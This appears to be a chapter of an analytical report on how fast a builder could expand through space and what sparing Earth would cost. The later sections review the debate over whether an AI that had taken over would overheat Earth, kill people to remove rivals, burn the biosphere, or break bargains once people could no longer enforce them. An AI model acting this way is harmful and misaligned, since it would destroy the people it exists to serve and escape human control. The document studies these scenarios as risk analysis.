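If making a kilogram of machines releases 100 megajoules of heat, boiling all the oceans would absorb the heat from making 4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of machines, or 4 percent of a thin swarm. A builder who only wanted to send seed factories into space would need far less cooling, so boiling the oceans makes sense only for a builder who stays on Earth long after industry could have left.

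Early industry could still do a lot of damage by digging. People now extract about 100 billion tons of material a year. If extraction grew 500-fold along with power use, industry would remove the equivalent of 12 centimetres of rock from all the world's land every year. That is less than a hundred-millionth of Earth's mass, but few farms or forests would last long if the digging were widespread.

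### When Mercury is not enough

Some designs need more of a particular element than Mercury can easily supply. Peters's partial swarm beyond Mars, for example, needs 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon. Only about 30 percent of Mercury is rock, and if a quarter of that is silicon, the rock holds about a fifth of the required amount. Mercury's core may contain more, but that silicon would be hard to reach. Venus and Earth each have several times as much silicon as the design needs, so even this swarm could be built using Venus instead of Earth.

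The giant planets hold even more material. Sandberg roughly estimates that they contain nearly 30 Earth masses of elements heavier than helium. But much of this lies beneath deep layers of gas, and lifting a kilogram off Jupiter takes about 1,800 megajoules, almost 30 times as much energy as lifting it off Earth.

The Sun contains even more material, with over 4,000 Earth masses of elements heavier than helium. Extracting them would require star lifting, in which a swarm focuses sunlight on part of the Sun's surface until gas escapes. Lifting a kilogram takes about 190,000 megajoules, ten times the figure Harry gives. Star lifting is usually proposed as a way to make the Sun last longer. *Lazarus Stars* (2022) finds that stars like the Sun radiate much more energy than this would take, but calls capturing the energy and storing the gas "massive hurdles". Harry considers using about 1 percent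 of the Sun's output to remove 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of gas a year. Only about 1.3 percent of the gas is heavier than helium, so collecting enough for one thin swarm at that rate would take about 1,500 years.

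## What does reaching other galaxies require, and what does delay cost?

To reach other galaxies, a planner needs a Dyson swarm only to power probe launches. The power required depends mostly on each probe's mass, and the second half of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan is based on a very light probe.

### A replicator of 30 grams

The replicator has to land on an asteroid or planet, gather sunlight and minerals, and grow into an industry that can launch probes to the other stars in its new galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg allow it 30 grams, which must include an AI, manipulator arms and some way of moving around.

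A replicator's blueprints would weigh little. DNA stores about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, so by one estimate three grams could hold all the data in the human world. The weight of the manufacturing equipment is much less certain. The designs cited range from a molecular assembler of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms to Freitas's 500-ton machine, a difference of a factor of 10²³, and nobody has built either one. Armstrong (2018), in *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, acknowledged that many people find 30 grams ridiculous, though he couldn't tell whether they thought it far too much or far too little.

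### Stopping at the other end

The launcher can stay at home, so a probe doesn't have to carry fuel to speed up. But it does have to carry fuel to slow down, and it must also slow the fuel it hasn't burned yet. For a final mass m₁ and a speed v, the mass at launch is

m₀ = m₁ e^((c/u) artanh(v/c)),

where c is the speed of light, u is the speed of the rocket's exhaust, and artanh is a function that grows without limit as v approaches c. A fusion rocket's exhaust moves at about 8.4 percent of light speed. To stop from 80 percent, the exponent is 1.10/0.084, or about 13, so the probe must weigh 450,000 times as much at launch as on arrival. For a 30-gram replicator, that is 13.6 tons, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 15. Stopping from 99 percent would take more than a billion tons.

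They therefore match each engine to a speed it can handle: fission to 50 percent of light speed, fusion to 80 percent and antimatter to 99 percent. They concede that the fission design may be the least conservative part of the plan, because it assumes that the engine extracts 90 percent of the possible energy from its uranium. If the engine extracted only 50 percent, the probe would weigh about 3,400 tons instead of 31.

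The calculation assumes that the rocket can use its own tanks and reactors as exhaust until only the 30-gram replicator is left. If the fusion engine had to weigh at least one ton, the launch mass would rise to about 450,000 tons.

There may be better ways to stop. A magnetic sail could brake against the target galaxy's magnetic field. Armstrong also describes Eric Drexler's idea of having the probe release the replicator with a reflective sail and push it backwards with a laser. The laser and its fuel fly on, so only the replicator has to stop. On trips to the most distant galaxies, the expansion of the universe provides much of the braking, because a coasting craft gradually loses speed relative to the galaxies around it.

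### Dust and spare probes

At 99 percent of light speed, a dust grain a hundredth of a millimetre wide hits with about 800 kilojoules, roughly the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive impacts up to that energy and repair itself. To expect one survivor, the builder must launch

N = e^(dAρ)

probes, where d is the distance, A the area of the probe's front and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies, N is about 31, and they round it up to 40. The slower probes need fewer than two, so they send a pair.

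These figures assume that each probe has a frontal area of only one square centimetre. A 5-kilogram probe might fold into a rod that thin, but a 15-ton probe would be 19 kilometres long even if it were as dense as iron. The number of probes needed grows exponentially with frontal area, so at 100 square centimetres, reaching each galaxy would take trillions of unshielded fusion probes under the same dust model.

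The heavy probes therefore need shields. One suggestion is a light, disposable shield that flies ahead and ionises incoming grains so that a magnetic field can deflect them. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) also finds that heavier probes can withstand larger grains.

Dust is much thicker inside galaxies than between them, and Armstrong and Sandberg think it may rule out launching directly from the Sun. In that case, the builder would first send probes to staging points a few thousand parsecs (one parsec is 3.26 light-years) outside the Milky Way. That would add perhaps ten thousand years or more to a journey of hundreds of millions of years.

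### Every galaxy at once

Armstrong and Sandberg would aim probes at every reachable galaxy from the start, whereas writers usually imagine a series of short hops, with each new colony gathering resources for the next. Reaching a distant galaxy takes no more launch energy than reaching a near one, because the probe just coasts for longer. Each arriving replicator would build a swarm and launch probes to the stars around it, so two or three generations could reach nearly every star.

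Launching the fusion version takes as much energy as the Sun gives off in six hours. There are 762 million galaxies in range, with two probes for each, and every probe carries 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, for a total of 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The launcher wastes half its energy and the collectors waste two thirds of the sunlight, so the swarm has to collect six times as much, or 8.2 × 10³⁰ joules.

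| Brakes | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies in range | Time with a full swarm | Time with a 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

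The preprint has two errors that could confuse anyone repeating the calculation. It gives the greatest distance to a target as 4.09 megaparsecs, or about 13 million light-years. The unit should be gigaparsecs, which are a thousand times larger, and the figure of 31 probes per galaxy is correct only with that unit. The preprint also lists the kinetic energy of the rocketless probe as 5.47 × 10¹⁸ joules, twice that of a probe five times as heavy at the same speed. The correct value is 5.47 × 10¹⁷ joules. The totals use the correct value, so neither error affects the launch times.

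The last column matters far more. The six-hour figure is for one very light machine and isn't a general estimate of the energy intergalactic expansion requires. Energy grows in proportion to the replicator's mass, so the 500-ton machine raises six hours to 11,400 years. Even a one-ton engine that stayed attached to the end would raise it to 23 years. Armstrong and Sandberg think the builder could cut the energy a hundredfold or a thousandfold by aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there.

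Probes can eventually reach more galaxies by stopping along the way than by flying straight to each one. Sandberg reports calculations showing that a probe that starts at 80 percent of light speed and stops every billion years to speed up again gets 60 percent farther than one that only coasts. That puts about four times as many galaxies in range.

### What the first probe needs

Launching one fusion probe takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ joules, including the launcher's losses. That is three years of the world's present energy use. An industry that used energy 500 times as fast would use that amount in about two days.

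About 230,000 square kilometres of collectors near Mercury, slightly less than the area of the United Kingdom, could gather the energy in a month. Growing to that area from one square kilometre takes 18 doublings, compared with 55 for a full swarm. The collectors would intercept about five trillionths of the Sun's light, far too little to affect Earth.

With a 500-ton replicator, a single launch would take 3 × 10²⁸ joules, or 50 million years of present energy use. This would require a swarm of collectors, but a small one. A swarm with 0.01 percent coverage could supply the energy in 27 days. A planner who only wants to launch the first probe as early as possible therefore does not need a full swarm, whichever replicator turns out to be possible.

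The launcher may take longer to build than the power supply. Accelerating a probe to 80 percent of light speed at 100,000 times Earth's gravity takes a track about 61 million kilometres long, slightly more than Mercury's distance from the Sun. The launch would last seven minutes, so the builder would have to store most of the energy beforehand. Armstrong and Sandberg note that pushing the probe with a laser or particle beam would avoid the need for such a long track. At an acceleration of one Earth gravity, though, the beam would have to stay on the probe for over a year, while the probe travelled more than half a light-year. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the launcher works and don't estimate how long it would take to build.

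### What cosmic expansion takes away

The space between groups of galaxies is stretching at an accelerating rate, so beyond a certain distance even light that leaves today will never arrive. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts this distance at 16.5 billion light-years and estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within it. (The totals in the table above are smaller because they count only bright galaxies and slower craft.)

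The limit moves inwards by about one light-year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is

3 × 1/(16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1/(5.5 × 10⁹).

Ord rounds the loss from a year's delay to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies. Dividing by 12 or 365 gives the loss from a delay of a month or a day.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Average number lost |
|---|---|---|
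| 1 day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | 0.01 |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | 0.3 |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 3 |
| 1 million years | 0.02 percent | 3 to 4 million |
| 1 billion years | 20 percent | 4 billion |

Galaxies pass out of reach in whole groups, so a month's delay would usually lose none. But Ord estimates that at least 10²¹ stars are within reach, so each day of delay loses more than 500 million of them on average. The proportion lost is nearly the same for slower craft. With fusion probes that can reach 762 million galaxies, the planner would lose one about every six or seven years.

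At these rates, a planner who wants to reach as many galaxies as possible could tolerate even the heavy replicator. If the launches took 11,400 years, the average probe would leave 5,700 years late, and the planner would lose about one galaxy in 900,000. With a swarm that covered only 1 percent of the Sun, the launches would take 1.1 million years, and the planner would lose about one galaxy in 10,000.

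In his figures, Ord assumes that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, has a constant density. Observations fit this assumption but don't prove it. If dark energy weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, there might be no limit on how many galaxies a craft could eventually reach, and delay would put even fewer out of reach. If it grew stronger, the expansion could one day tear galaxies apart, leaving less time to reach them.

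### Lives lost to delay, and why safety still wins

The loss from delay looks far larger if we count the people who might have lived. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, and estimates that it contains 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, each century of delay would mean 10²³ fewer lives, or more than 10¹³ a second. If computers around each star ran simulated people instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

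Bostrom argues that safety matters more than speed, because failing to expand at all would lose far more than expanding late. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Ord's figures favour patience even more strongly, since the reachable volume takes 50 million years to shrink by 1 percent. Bostrom counts the starlight that goes unused, whereas Ord counts the galaxies that move out of reach. Ord also points out that starlight carries away less than 0.1 percent of the stars' mass. If a civilization could get energy from the rest, for example by dropping it into black holes, the wasted light would hardly matter.

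On either estimate, a very small increase in the chance of success justifies waiting. Based on the number of galaxies lost, a year's delay is worthwhile if the increase is more than one in 5 billion, and a month's delay if it is more than one in 60 billion. Faster probes could also justify waiting. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) concludes that the receding galaxies do not call for a "grand strategy of haste".

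The argument has limits. Bostrom notes that people who care mainly about those alive today should give speed more weight, because those people may die before they can benefit. But *On the value of advancing progress* (Ord, 2024) argues that the case for speed depends on whether faster progress also brings forward humanity's end. If it does, hurrying may do no good or even cause harm. A planner that wants the earliest possible launch for its own sake doesn't care how many galaxies a delay would put out of reach, so these calculations wouldn't persuade it to wait.

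### When someone else is racing

The discussion so far has assumed a single planner with no competitors. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asks what happens when many independent groups spread from star to star and whoever arrives first keeps what they find. He assumes that the groups' values vary and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system.

In his model, the number of new colonies that each colony founds at the frontier is

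G = R/(CA).

R is the amount of resources the colony has gathered, C is the amount needed to launch one seed (Hanson's word for a colonising craft) and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. If G is greater than 1, the colonies at the frontier are multiplying. Some of them could then pull ahead by leaving a little sooner or flying a little farther, though they would have fewer descendants. Those descendants would become the new frontier, and this would repeat until G fell to 1. Each colony would then use its resources to launch seeds, only one of which would survive to found another colony. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy fuel and moves on.

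But competition doesn't necessarily favour leaving early. Hanson finds that frontier colonists should wait to launch until growth at home begins to slow, because until then staying longer produces enough extra seeds to justify the delay. He suggests the same may apply to the first departure from the solar system.

Sandberg agrees that gathering resources first can win a race. In one of his examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources flies straight to a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group would take 361 years flying straight there, but it can arrive after 214 years if it first spends a few decades or less collecting resources from nearby stars.

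He doubts that the race would use up most of the universe's resources, though. If probes fly directly to distant galaxies, there are only a few generations of colonies, so selection has less time to work. Dust and radiation also limit how fast a probe can usefully go, so beyond some point more energy gives no advantage. Rivals who had both reached that limit might still waste a great deal by launching huge numbers of probes, each with a small chance of winning.

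The date of launch itself matters surprisingly little over long distances. Ignoring cosmic expansion, a probe that leaves d years after a rival catches up over a distance of L light-years if it is faster by a fraction of roughly

vd/L,

where v is the speed as a fraction of light speed. At 80 percent of light speed, a probe that left a month late would make up the time over a billion light-years by flying less than one part in 10 billion faster. To reach the nearest star first, it would have to be 1.6 percent faster.

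A month's lead in building industry at home matters much more. If capacity doubles every 7.6 months, the leader always has about 10 percent more power than a rival one month behind. Under the braking formula, 10 percent more energy per probe raises its speed by about 0.3 percent, even after adding the extra fuel needed to stop. On a trip of a billion light-years, the faster probe arrives more than 3 million years earlier. If capacity doubled every nine days, a month's lead would give the leader ten times its rival's power. The leader might also take Mercury or the best orbits before its rival could use them.

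A lone planner who delays by a month loses one part in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies, but a planner with a close rival could lose nearly all of them. The larger loss is possible only while both sides are still growing and neither has reached the highest useful speed.

Distant aliens would create much less urgency. If they expanded at 80 percent of light speed and met our probes a billion light-years away in every direction, a year's delay would move that border inwards by 0.4 light-years. We would lose about one part in 800 million of our territory, only about six times the yearly loss to cosmic expansion.

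The dangerous race is therefore the one between groups in the same solar system, who may be able to prevent it by agreement. Hanson (2008) later wrote that how our descendants treat their surroundings depends on how strongly they coordinate. If the groups could make a binding agreement before any launch about who gets which galaxies, a month's delay would again lose them only one part in 60 billion of what they could reach.

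## How much time would sacrificing Earth save, and would a planner do it?

Ruining Earth would probably let a planner expand only a few days to a few years sooner. Most of the time saved would come from letting industry overheat the planet. Leaving a gap in the swarm so that sunlight reaches Earth would delay expansion by about an hour, and mining Earth's rock would save time only if the builder insisted on heavy collectors. Whether a planner would accept the delay to spare Earth depends on what it wants and whether it has rivals.

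### The price of a limit on heat

Suppose the planner caps industry on Earth at 32 times today's power, which would eventually cause about 1 K of warming, and moves all further growth into space. Without the cap, industry on Earth could double n more times before the planner moved it. With the cap, those doublings happen in space, so the delay is

Δt = n(D_S − D_E),

where D_S and D_E are the doubling times in space and on Earth. If industry grows equally fast in both places, the cap costs nothing.

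Ten more doublings on Earth would bring industry to about 33,000 times today's power, far beyond what people could survive. The table shows how much time a planner would lose by moving those ten doublings into space.

| Doubling time on Earth | Doubling takes 1 percent longer in space | 10 percent longer | Twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 weeks | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1 month | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
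| 1 week | 17 hours | 1 week | 10 weeks |

These estimates of the delay are somewhat too high, because factories on Earth could keep sending machines into space after reaching the cap. But the formula assumes that machines able to copy themselves in space exist by then. If they don't, growth stalls until engineers develop them. A planner who intended to respect the cap would therefore start developing them early.

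### The price of light and rock

On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, the swarm doubles every 7.6 months, so it makes up for small losses quickly. Leaving an opening that follows Earth and adding a mirror to keep the swarm's infrared away from the planet would delay completion by an hour at most.

Earth's material is no help to someone building a swarm of thin collectors. The oceans weigh 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, more than the entire swarm, and the builder would have to remove them before the surface could get hot enough for fast mining. Launching the swarm from somewhere else would be quicker.

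For heavy collectors, by contrast, mining Earth would save about 20 years. Launching enough material for Armstrong and Sandberg's heavy swarm would take about 140 years if a builder mined Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon together, and about 120 if it also mined Earth, even allowing for the removal of the oceans. These estimates assume surface temperatures of 2,000 K and one joule of waste heat for each joule used to lift material. But the builder would save much more time by making the collectors thinner.

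The last column of the next table uses Ord's estimate that a year's delay puts one in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies out of range.

| What the planner does for Earth | Time lost | What it gives up in the solar system | Reachable galaxies lost through delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps industrial heat | 17 hours to 10 years | Almost nothing | 1 in 2.6 trillion to 1 in 500 million |
| Lets sunlight in and keeps infrared out | An hour at most | 0.0014 percent of the Sun's light | 1 in 40 trillion at most |
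| Leaves Earth's material alone (thin collectors) | None | Half the mass of the rocky bodies | None |
| Leaves Earth's material alone (heavy collectors) | About 20 years | Half the mass of the rocky bodies | 1 in 250 million |

For a planner who wants to reach as many galaxies as possible, time matters far more than the solar system's sunlight or rock. The Sun is one of at least 10²¹ stars within reach. Once the probes had left, the planner would lose no more by giving up the whole solar system forever than by a delay of about 0.2 milliseconds.

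### What others have estimated

The best-known estimate comes from a debate about whether a superintelligent AI would kill people. Soares (2023) argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy them. In reply, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He thought that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by "more like a month than a year". He expected a delay of hours or days if AI advances extremely fast, which he finds implausible.

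These figures are consistent. At Ord's rate, a five-year delay loses one part in a billion, and a delay of about two days loses one part in a trillion. A month falls between the two. Christiano also considered the climate damage from rapid industrial growth much more important than the Dyson swarm, which agrees with the table.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a similar range. It estimates that keeping people alive would slow industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, which would mean giving up well under a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach. In an online discussion about boiling the oceans, one participant's median estimate of the time saved was only several days, though they considered a few months plausible.

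These are all guesses by people in the same debate, so their agreement is weak evidence. They also seem to assume that industry will grow very quickly. If it doubles every month on Earth and 10 percent more slowly in space, the formula gives a month's delay. But if it doubles once a year on Earth, the delay is about a month only if doubling takes just 1 percent longer in space. That seems too optimistic for early machines on the Moon, so with yearly doubling, a delay of a year or more is a better guess.

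### A small cost is still a cost

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a planner wouldn't necessarily spare Earth just because doing so would require little sacrifice. He compares Earth's sunlight to $77 out of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a stranger's project, but he has no reason to unless he wants to. Even if he gave away $77 at a time at random until the money ran out, he could pay for only about 2 billion things, far fewer than the number of possible things.

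Yudkowsky also points out that keeping people alive would take little energy, even in a small solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. A superintelligence that cared about people could easily spare that much, and a larger solar system wouldn't make an indifferent one any more likely to do so.

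Soares applies the same reasoning to burning living things as fuel. He recalls, without having checked recently, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. This is about right as a global average if the biosphere holds 10²³ joules. An indifferent AI could take both this energy and the Sun's, as long as the biosphere yielded more energy than it took to harvest.

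That much energy could run an industry using 32 times today's power for about five years, so it might help early on. A full swarm would collect the same amount in less than a third of a millisecond. Burning the biosphere would therefore save time only if early growth were limited by energy rather than machines, and solar panels could be built instead of the harvesting machines. Christiano calls the gain a rounding error compared with the time saved by ignoring Earth's climate.

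An AI might also want to remove people because they could build a second superintelligence. Soares thinks that killing them would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this, or than making everything the AI builds safe from a rival. Christiano agrees that a weak AI might kill people to win a conflict, but he thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion with much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter added that giving every person several superintelligent guards would not take much more resources than feeding that person. These replies are convincing for an AI that already controls most industry, but less so for one that has just taken over and could use the guards for other work.

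In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and MIRI president Soares describe how this might end. According to *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* (Johnson, 2026), an AI in their scenario keeps building fusion plants until Earth is too hot for people but not for factories. The oceans boil away as coolant, and the AI eventually turns all of Earth's matter into factories, solar panels and computers.

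The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* cites Freitas's paper on machines that eat the biosphere as further reading on the boiling oceans, but the heat would have to come from fusion, not from burning living things.

The story is physically possible, but it describes a builder that keeps growing industry on Earth long after it could have moved. If industry doubles every year, it takes about 22 years to reach 10²⁰ watts, enough to evaporate the oceans in 15 months. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors could deliver the same power about 22 years after the first square kilometre started work on Mercury, or six years if processing took one year instead of five. This excludes the time needed to reach Mercury and build that first square kilometre. Even so, an AI that wanted to expand quickly would have good reason to move long before the oceans boiled, though Earth might already be too hot for people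 by the time it moved.

### How much concern would be enough?

Sparing Earth would require so small a sacrifice that a planner might do it even if it cared about people only slightly. One trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year. Christiano notes that most societies would spend far more than that on preserving nature, helping aliens or honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy, as people's are, and sees many ways an AI might come to care a little about the civilization that created it. This is a good answer to the comparison with Arnault, since such an AI would not regard humanity as just one of billions of possible causes.

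*Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies that AI is unlikely to care about people even a little. Soares thinks giving an AI a tiny amount of the right kind of concern is almost as hard as fully aligning it with human values.

Redwood Research tries to put numbers on the disagreement, assuming that AI systems hostile to their developers' intentions have already taken over:

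- The chance that they have at least a small motivation to keep people alive is about 85 percent. This could be their own concern or a payment from someone else.
- The chance that a small motivation is not enough is about 20 percent.
- That leaves about a 70 percent chance that a small motivation exists and is enough.

After adjusting for the possibility of stronger concern and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, Redwood Research estimates a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people and a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. One reader who accepted the argument's structure put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. No experiment or calculation so far can show whether that chance is closer to 85 or 15 percent, so most of the disagreement about Earth's fate is about what AI systems would want.

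Part of the dispute is about what "slight" concern means. A billionth of the reachable galaxies is still about 20 galaxies, and a planner might like Earth but like 20 galaxies more. Suppose the planner gives a living Earth the value w and can reach N galaxies. If every galaxy is worth as much as the last, it spares Earth only when

w > ΔN,

where ΔN is the number of galaxies lost. For a month's delay, this is about 0.3 on average, so Earth has to be worth as much as a third of a galaxy. If instead value rises with the logarithm of N, so that each extra galaxy matters less than the one before, the condition is

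w > ΔN/N ≈ 1/(60 billion).

A weight of w = 1 means that Earth is worth as much as 2.7 times as many galaxies. A planner of the second kind would spare Earth even if it cared very little about it. The first kind would spare Earth only if it valued Earth more than billions of star systems. Many people do value Earth that much, and few would kill everyone on it in exchange for another galaxy, but nothing in physics requires a planner to feel the same way.

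Impatience can also outweigh slight concern. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI that considers a month's delay much worse than losing one part in a million of everything it wants. Such an AI would not have to be very impatient by human standards. An investor who discounts the future by 3 percent a year loses about one part in 400 of the value by waiting a month, which is 150 million times the share of galaxies that a month's delay puts out of reach. A planner with that discount rate would care little about galaxies it could reach only after hundreds of millions of years, so it would be more likely to want an early swarm.

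An AI that cared slightly about people might still not keep Earth habitable. Redwood Research notes that an AI could boil the oceans and keep people alive in shelters, or scan their brains and run them as software, which might take only about a trillionth of its resources. Growing food for 8 billion people under lamps would take slightly less than a trillionth of the Sun's output, by the figures in the chapter on sunlight. An AI that wanted people to survive using as few resources as possible would probably choose shelters over a habitable planet.

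Soares also argues that people who protect nature might still redesign it, for example to end the suffering of wild animals. An AI that cared about something like humans might likewise replace them with a version it preferred. An AI's concern would protect Earth only if it extended to the living things already here and the conditions they need.

### Would bargaining help?

People might be able to pay an AI to leave Earth alone. Those who hope for this often appeal to the economic law of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries that make their own hot dogs and buns need 26 and 50 hours. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

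But Yudkowsky points out that the law does not imply that trade is always more profitable than taking the other side's land. It assumes that both sides continue to exist. Cars replaced horses even though horses could still do useful work, because that work was not always worth the cost of their hay. For trade to be more profitable to the AI, people would have to use Earth's sunlight to make something worth more to it than anything it could make with that sunlight. This is a strong objection to relying on trade after an AI has gained full control.

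People have more to offer before then. Johnson reports the philosopher William MacAskill's argument that a risk-averse AI might prefer guaranteed resources from cooperating with people to a risky takeover attempt. This bargain looks attractive for an AI that wants to reach as many galaxies as possible, because even a very small increase in its chance of success would justify a month's delay to spare Earth. Redwood Research adds that impatient AIs would be more willing to make deals with humans, because much of what they want would lose its value before they finished a takeover.

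The weakness of such a bargain is that the AI would have to keep its promise after people could no longer enforce it. An AI might do so if it valued its reputation with other AI systems, but an AI with no peers would need some other reason.

Redwood Research suggests that aliens whom the AI meets later might also reward it for having kept people alive. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store scans of people's brains and sell them to aliens, though he considers this a kind of death. If aliens would accept scans, this trade would give the AI no reason to protect Earth's climate, because it could sell the scans and still use the planet.

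### What each schedule would do to Earth

A planner who cares only about launching the first probe as early as possible would ruin Earth to save even an hour. But overheating the planet does little to speed up the supply of energy for the launch. Industry at 32 times today's power could supply enough energy for one fusion probe in about 34 days if it devoted all its power to the task. Letting that industry keep growing would save about one day if it doubled every year and nine days if it doubled every month. In either case, its power would less than double in that time, which would not make Earth uninhabitable.

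The planner's main reason to overheat Earth would be to build the launcher sooner or test more designs at once. This could save much more time, but nobody knows how long developing an intergalactic probe would take or how much a larger industry would help. After the first launch, this planner would no longer have a reason to harm Earth.

Building a full swarm as early as possible is the most dangerous goal for Earth. It requires far more industry than building a single probe, so every difference between growth on Earth and in space matters more. It also gives the planner a reason to block all of Earth's sunlight. Whether the planner would do so depends largely on how it defines "full". An opening in the swarm that follows Earth leaves 99.9986 percent of the Sun's light for the swarm. A planner satisfied with nearly all the light might count that as full, but one that insisted on all of it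 would close the opening, even though it would gain almost nothing.

The goal of eventually reaching as much of space as possible leaves a planner the most room for patience, because a delay would set that goal back far less than a hasty mistake. *On Eating the Sun* argues that a civilization acting as a single agent would want to develop technology quickly but would be careful about decisions that are hard to reverse. Ruining Earth is one such decision, and it would put at risk working factories, the people who understand them, and a record of billions of years of evolution that might be useful.

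But patience alone does not protect Earth. A careful planner could spend a century testing its probes while industry overheated the planet, or could first store copies of everything useful elsewhere. Sparing Earth causes no delay only when something other than industry limits the speed of expansion, such as tests that can't be rushed. Even then, the planner would have to leave a gap in its swarm for sunlight and keep the swarm's infrared away from Earth. A planner that valued only galaxies would refuse if it expected to gain even slightly by refusing.

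### When days decide who wins

Competition could lead even a planner who cares about Earth to sacrifice it. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Expanding a few days faster gains society as a whole almost nothing, but it can give one side a much larger share of the resources. Each side might overheat Earth for fear of falling behind, even if it would prefer to keep the planet habitable.

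Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the pressure to rush would end early, and Earth's fate would depend on the winner's values. If several AI systems remain close in power for years, the pressure could last throughout the period when the choice is whether to keep industry on Earth or move it into space.

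An agreement to cap heat on Earth could remove most of this pressure, because none of the rivals would fall behind. The cap would also be fairly easy to check, since satellites could detect the infrared from any industry large enough to warm the planet by several degrees. Growth in space would be harder to monitor, and the rivals would need a separate agreement about Mercury and the best orbits.
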